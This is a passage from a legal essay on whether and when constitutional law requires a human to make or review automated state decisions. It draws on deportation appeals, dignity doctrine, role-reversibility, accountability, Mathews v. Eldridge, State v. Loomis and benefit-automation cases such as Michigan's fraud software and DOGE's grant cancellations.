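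Deportation can be undone in theory, because the person can come back. In *Kiarie and Byndloss* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered the Home Office's practice of removing foreign offenders first and letting them appeal from abroad. None of the 72 people who had appealed this way had succeeded. The judges thought it hard for appellants to find a lawyer, obtain expert evidence and testify from another country. They held that the government had not shown that removing the two men in the case before their appeals struck a fair balance. Later that year the Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to students whom the Home Office had accused of cheating, based on voice-recognition software. It held that an appeal from abroad was not an adequate remedy for them, because they needed to give evidence in person. The government has since revived the policy for some countries, with hearings by video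 link.

The remedy is to suspend deportation automatically when someone appeals, as the European Court of Human Rights requires where that person faces a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Everyone who appeals then in effect gets human review before any harm occurs. This would also work for many automated decisions. For example, nobody would have to pay a fine until an official had answered their objection. But suspension protects only people who object in time, so it suits measures that people are sure to notice. It would defeat measures that depend on surprise, such as freezing an account before the money leaves the country.

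Secret surveillance fails every condition, because people cannot complain about something they don't know about. In *Klass* (1978) the Strasbourg court accepted that secrecy may be unavoidable, but held that the procedures must then provide safeguards equivalent to those that individuals could otherwise invoke. The CJEU requires authorities to notify people once notification no longer endangers the investigation, which may be years later. By then officials have read the data, and a review cannot undo that. This is why the CJEU did not let France replace prior approval with a later check.

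A law can also require a review that does not depend on a complaint. Britain's 2025 Act allows the police to keep an automated decision secret from the person affected, for example to protect an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody has objected. This helps people who do not know about the decision or find it too much trouble to complain, so it reaches all 2,000 people in the example above instead of 360. But the Act sets no fixed deadline, and the police reconsider their own decision, whereas in secret surveillance the European Court of Human Rights looks for a supervisor independent of the authority carrying it out.

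## Are there reasons other than proportionality to require a human?

In most of the arguments so far, a person is needed to catch the software's errors, weigh what it can't weigh, or put things right afterwards. Suppose software did all of this at least as well as a good official. It isn't clear that current models can do this when they balance rights, but assuming it lets us see which objections remain.

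Some people would still object to a machine deciding whom the state locks up. A court has to know whether they are objecting to a burden on the person or to something the state may never do. The court can consider a burden at the balancing step, where a large enough public gain may outweigh it. But no gain can outweigh an absolute prohibition, so a measure that violates one is unlawful even if it passes all four steps of the test.

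### Treating people as objects

Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. German lawyers explain this with the "object formula", which goes back to Kant and holds that the state violates dignity when it makes a person a mere object of its power. German courts don't balance dignity against other interests, so no other interest can justify a violation, just as none can justify torture.

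In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court used this idea to strike down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the passengers as objects, without rights, to save other people, and that the number of people it might save on the ground made no difference.

Applied to software, the argument is that a program handles a person as a set of data, and only another person can recognise them as a person. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, read the GDPR's limits on automated decisions this way, as expressing a principle that people and their dignity outrank machines and economic efficiency. They take their motto from the constitution of the German state of Bremen, which says that the human being stands above technology and the machine. They trace the GDPR's rule to a 1978 French law that barred judges from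 basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automatically produced profile.

An absolute ban on violating dignity has to be narrow. If every automated decision violated dignity, Finland's 14.5 million automated tax decisions a year would all be violations that nothing could justify. The Federal Constitutional Court recognized this problem in a 1970 wiretapping case. It said that the formula against treating people as mere objects only indicates a direction, because people are often mere objects of the law when they have to obey it regardless of their interests. A violation requires treatment that fundamentally calls into question their status as a subject.

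The airliner case also shows that having a human decide does not guarantee dignity. The law left the order to shoot to the defence minister, and the court objected to what the minister could order. It would have had the same objection if a computer had given the order.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, challenges the assumption that people respect dignity better than machines do. A welfare applicant may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may simply dislike them. An impersonal system could spare them that. Huq mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is weak evidence about state decisions, because those users chose the chatbot and could close it.

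Dignity still supports a more specific demand. The Federal Constitutional Court said in 1959 that a person should be able to speak before a judge decides and influence the decision, rather than be merely its object. Software that ignores what people tell it fails this demand, and so does an official who doesn't read their letters. If software took in what people said and changed its decision accordingly, dignity would rule it out only on the view that being heard means being heard by a person. That view is most plausible for killing and imprisonment. For a parking fine, the unpleasant feeling of dealing with a machine is better treated as a small burden at the balancing step.

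### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that whoever passes judgment should be vulnerable to judgment in turn, which they call role-reversibility. A juror in a dangerous driving case probably drives too, and knows that she could one day be the defendant. When people judge one another on these terms, judgment is a form of self-government.

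They consider this one of the best reasons to keep criminal juries, though not the reason juries were created. Their argument would hold even if machines got better results than human judges by every measure. By their standard, the legal system will be ready for machine judges when machines also stand trial.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He agrees that democracy requires role-reversibility while judges are human, but argues that this formal ideal serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, we distrust rulers who are exempt from their own laws partly because they have little reason to make those laws bearable. Software gains nothing from an exemption. The people who commission it might, but they can be subject to it too, since a speed camera can photograph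 a minister's car as easily as anyone else's.

Many decisions that people make now also lack role-reversibility. An officer who refuses a foreigner a visa is usually a citizen of the country and so will never need a visa for it. Applied strictly to visas, where states already automate a good deal, the argument would rule out the officer as well as the software. It fits the criminal jury much better.

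Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later added, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already argued that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

But some of what we call mercy is owed, such as the tax waivers that the German constitution may require. Granting those is a matter of balancing, which the machine in this thought experiment does as well as a person. A state that lost the other kind of mercy, forgiveness beyond what the law requires, might be worse, but it would not be restricting anyone's rights disproportionately. Reciprocity is therefore a reason for a constitution to reserve some offices for people, and its strength doesn't depend on the burden in a particular case.

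### Someone who answers for it

Accountability is a separate reason to require a human, because nobody can vote a program out of office, dismiss it or call it before a parliamentary committee. German constitutional law requires an unbroken chain of democratic legitimacy from the voters, through parliament and ministers, to whoever exercises the state's power. Koulu observes more generally that law gives a human decision-maker both the power to decide and the responsibility for due process and for justifying the result. If software wrongly stops a benefit, and the agency blames the supplier while the supplier blames the agency's data, the state has used its power without anyone being accountable for it.

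A person can be accountable for a decision without having made it. Ministers answer to parliament for thousands of decisions they never see. A statute could make a named official responsible for everything a system decides, with a duty to explain errors and the power to switch the system off. Responsibility would then be clearer than if a junior reviewer approved 300 results a day and took the blame for any error.

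Accountability requires that the responsible person learn of a system's errors and face consequences for ignoring them. Naming that person is not enough, since Robodebt had officials and ministers at every level and still ran for about four years. Accountability is a reason to involve a person at some point, but not to have a person make each decision.

Most of this objection belongs outside the balancing step, because an authority that has no legal power to act acts unlawfully however proportionate the measure is. But part of it does affect the balancing. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats an interference as more serious when the connections made by software are hard to retrace, and nobody can properly answer for a decision that nobody can retrace.

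### Huq's alternative

Huq looked for a general justification of a right to a human decision and found none. He considered overall accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and the effects on society.

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to be a perfect argument for requiring a human decision, but Huq replies that we should count all the errors a system makes with and without human review. Reviewers also overturn correct results, so for every Catherine Taylor there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who wins an appeal she should have lost.

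He supports this with the history of federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

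The pipes are a good example of how insisting on human decisions can make outcomes worse. The sentencing example is weaker, because longer and shorter sentences are not simply errors, and some of the new variation may reflect real differences between defendants. Counting total errors is also a poor way to assess restrictions of constitutional rights, since those rights belong to individuals. Huq points out that criminal law knowingly accepts some wrongful convictions, but it also lets each convicted person appeal, even if the trial system works well overall.

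Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. The software should avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He prefers testing the whole system to having people re-examine single cases. Such tests resemble the system audits that the CJEU requires in addition to human review.

Huq (2020) makes an exception for decisions with an ethical or normative element. He thought machines should not make them and did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. Balancing rights is such a decision, so his article does not support letting software balance rights on its own. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly answer the claim that people decide worse than machines by arguing that decisions about people have a moral and emotional side that algorithms may never master. Huq's exception,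 though, depends on what machines can do, so it would no longer apply if software could balance rights as well as a person.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a conclusion similar to Huq's. He finds that the right has failed to achieve any of its aims, including accuracy and dignity, and wants the law to protect human agency by involving people before, after and "above" the loop.

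Another possible reason to require a human is that people prefer to deal with other people. Huq doubts that this preference can support a right, and thinks that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, also suggests that the public may come to demand decisions by AI. But a preference can matter even if it is not permanent. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the past justifications for new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Such support is a reason for a legislature to create a right to a human decision, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether a particular measure is proportionate.

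### Each case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Of these objections, his is the closest to proportionality, because the balancing step may also require assessing one person's circumstances.

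The argument is strong against software that scores people by their resemblance to others. Huq accepts part of it. He sees no general objection to using statistics to predict things like whether a defendant will miss court. But finding that somebody committed fraud is different, because the penalty gives a claimant no reason to be honest if the software would flag her whether or not she cheated.

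Huq thinks a person penalised for fraud can't complain that the penalty deters poorly, since deterrence is the state's interest and not hers. Under the proportionality test she can, because the state must show that its measure helps to achieve its aim. A fraud penalty that falls on honest and dishonest people alike would be hard to justify at the suitability step. The same objection would apply to a decision by an official who relied on the same statistics.

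Binns's argument applies less clearly to a language model that reads a claimant's letter and weighs what it says. The model learned from other texts, but officials also learn from earlier cases. Binns himself sees difficulties with relying on people, since individual justice can conflict with consistency and an agency may distribute human judgment unevenly. If the agency sends officials only the cases where the software's confidence is lowest, they will never review a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence.

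### Due process in the United States

American courts have no general proportionality test. Instead, they ask whether the state has taken someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". This requirement concerns procedure, so it is directly relevant to whether a person must take part in the decision.

Like proportionality, the right to a hearing applies differently to general rules and to decisions about individuals. In 1908 the US Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners in Denver whom the city had charged for paving their street. In 1915 it did not require one when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. Under these decisions, the German curfew would not have required a hearing either, because it was a general rule.

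The leading case on decisions about individuals is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three factors and held that the later hearing was sufficient, partly because such decisions usually rest on written medical reports and a hearing would add little to them. The dissenting justices pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home in the meantime.

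| Factor in *Mathews* | Nearest part of the proportionality test | What it asks about a human check |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | The burden, at the balancing step | How badly would a wrong decision hurt the person? |
| The risk of error, and the probable value of further safeguards | Necessity | How many errors would a person prevent? |
| The government's interest, including cost | The gain, at the balancing step | What would the check cost? |

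Suppose an agency automatically stops 100,000 people's benefits a year and 2 percent of these decisions are wrong. Officials would need 50,000 hours to review each case for half an hour beforehand, a year's work for about 30 people. If they caught three quarters of the 2,000 errors, they would spare 1,500 people from wrongly losing their benefits, at about 33 hours of work for each. If the software were wrong in only 0.1 percent of cases, the same work would spare 75 people, at about 667 hours each. The case for a human check therefore weakens as the software becomes more accurate, both under *Mathews* and under the CJEU's reasoning about suitability.

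Huq cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who objected in 1976 that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. Dignity and reciprocity have no obvious place among the three factors. When American law does require people, it uses a separate rule, the right to a jury in criminal trials, much as German law does for imprisonment. Huq reasons that if a judge may not replace the jury, a machine certainly may not.

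### A score that may not decide

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not examine how the program worked and that it scored him using data about groups.

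In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing if they observe its limits, but may not make it the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, wrote that a judge who considers such a score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

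Huq reads the ruling as excluding full automation, so it requires a person to decide. However, its test is hard to apply, because a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has determined something in that case. Judges can also usually find independent reasons for a sentence after they have seen the score. Abrahamson's requirement would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

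### Benefits, grants and ChatGPT

*The Algorithm Said No*, a commentary in The Contrarian on automated benefit decisions, argues that due process guarantees a reason, a hearing and a human decision-maker, and that automation removes all three. It gives examples from three states. Indiana's system cut off Omega Young's benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died. Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. An audit found 93 percent of the software's flags wrong, and the state paid $20 million. A court struck down the algorithm that Arkansas had used to cut home care for disabled people.

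These cases clearly show how much it matters to give people a reason and a hearing. They are weaker evidence for requiring a human decision-maker, because the systems were so bad that the people affected could object to them without asking who should have decided. The claimants whom the Michigan Supreme Court allowed to sue for damages in 2022 complained that the state had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to respond.

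In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the cancellation of humanities grants worth about $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT in deciding which grants to cancel, but people made the final decisions. According to JBizNews' *Judge Issues Scathing 143 Page Ruling Against DOGE for Using ChatGPT*, the staff were looking for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a museum lost $349,000 meant for a new heating and cooling system. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that McMahon criticised how DOGE had used ChatGPT, found the government's actions unconstitutional, and held that DOGE's officials had no authority to direct them. This lack of authority is the simplest form of the accountability objection, and neither a better model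 nor a more careful review of its output would have fixed it.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes an older American arrangement in which civil servants ensured fair administration and due process by running the social safety net. The paper presents DOGE's mass layoffs and rapid deployment of AI as a hasty response to agencies that lawmakers had for decades denied the means to modernise.

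Nevada kept human referees for its rulings on unemployment benefits but planned to have a tool write the drafts. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee reviews every draft. Referees who agree with a draft only have to sign it, while those who disagree must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.
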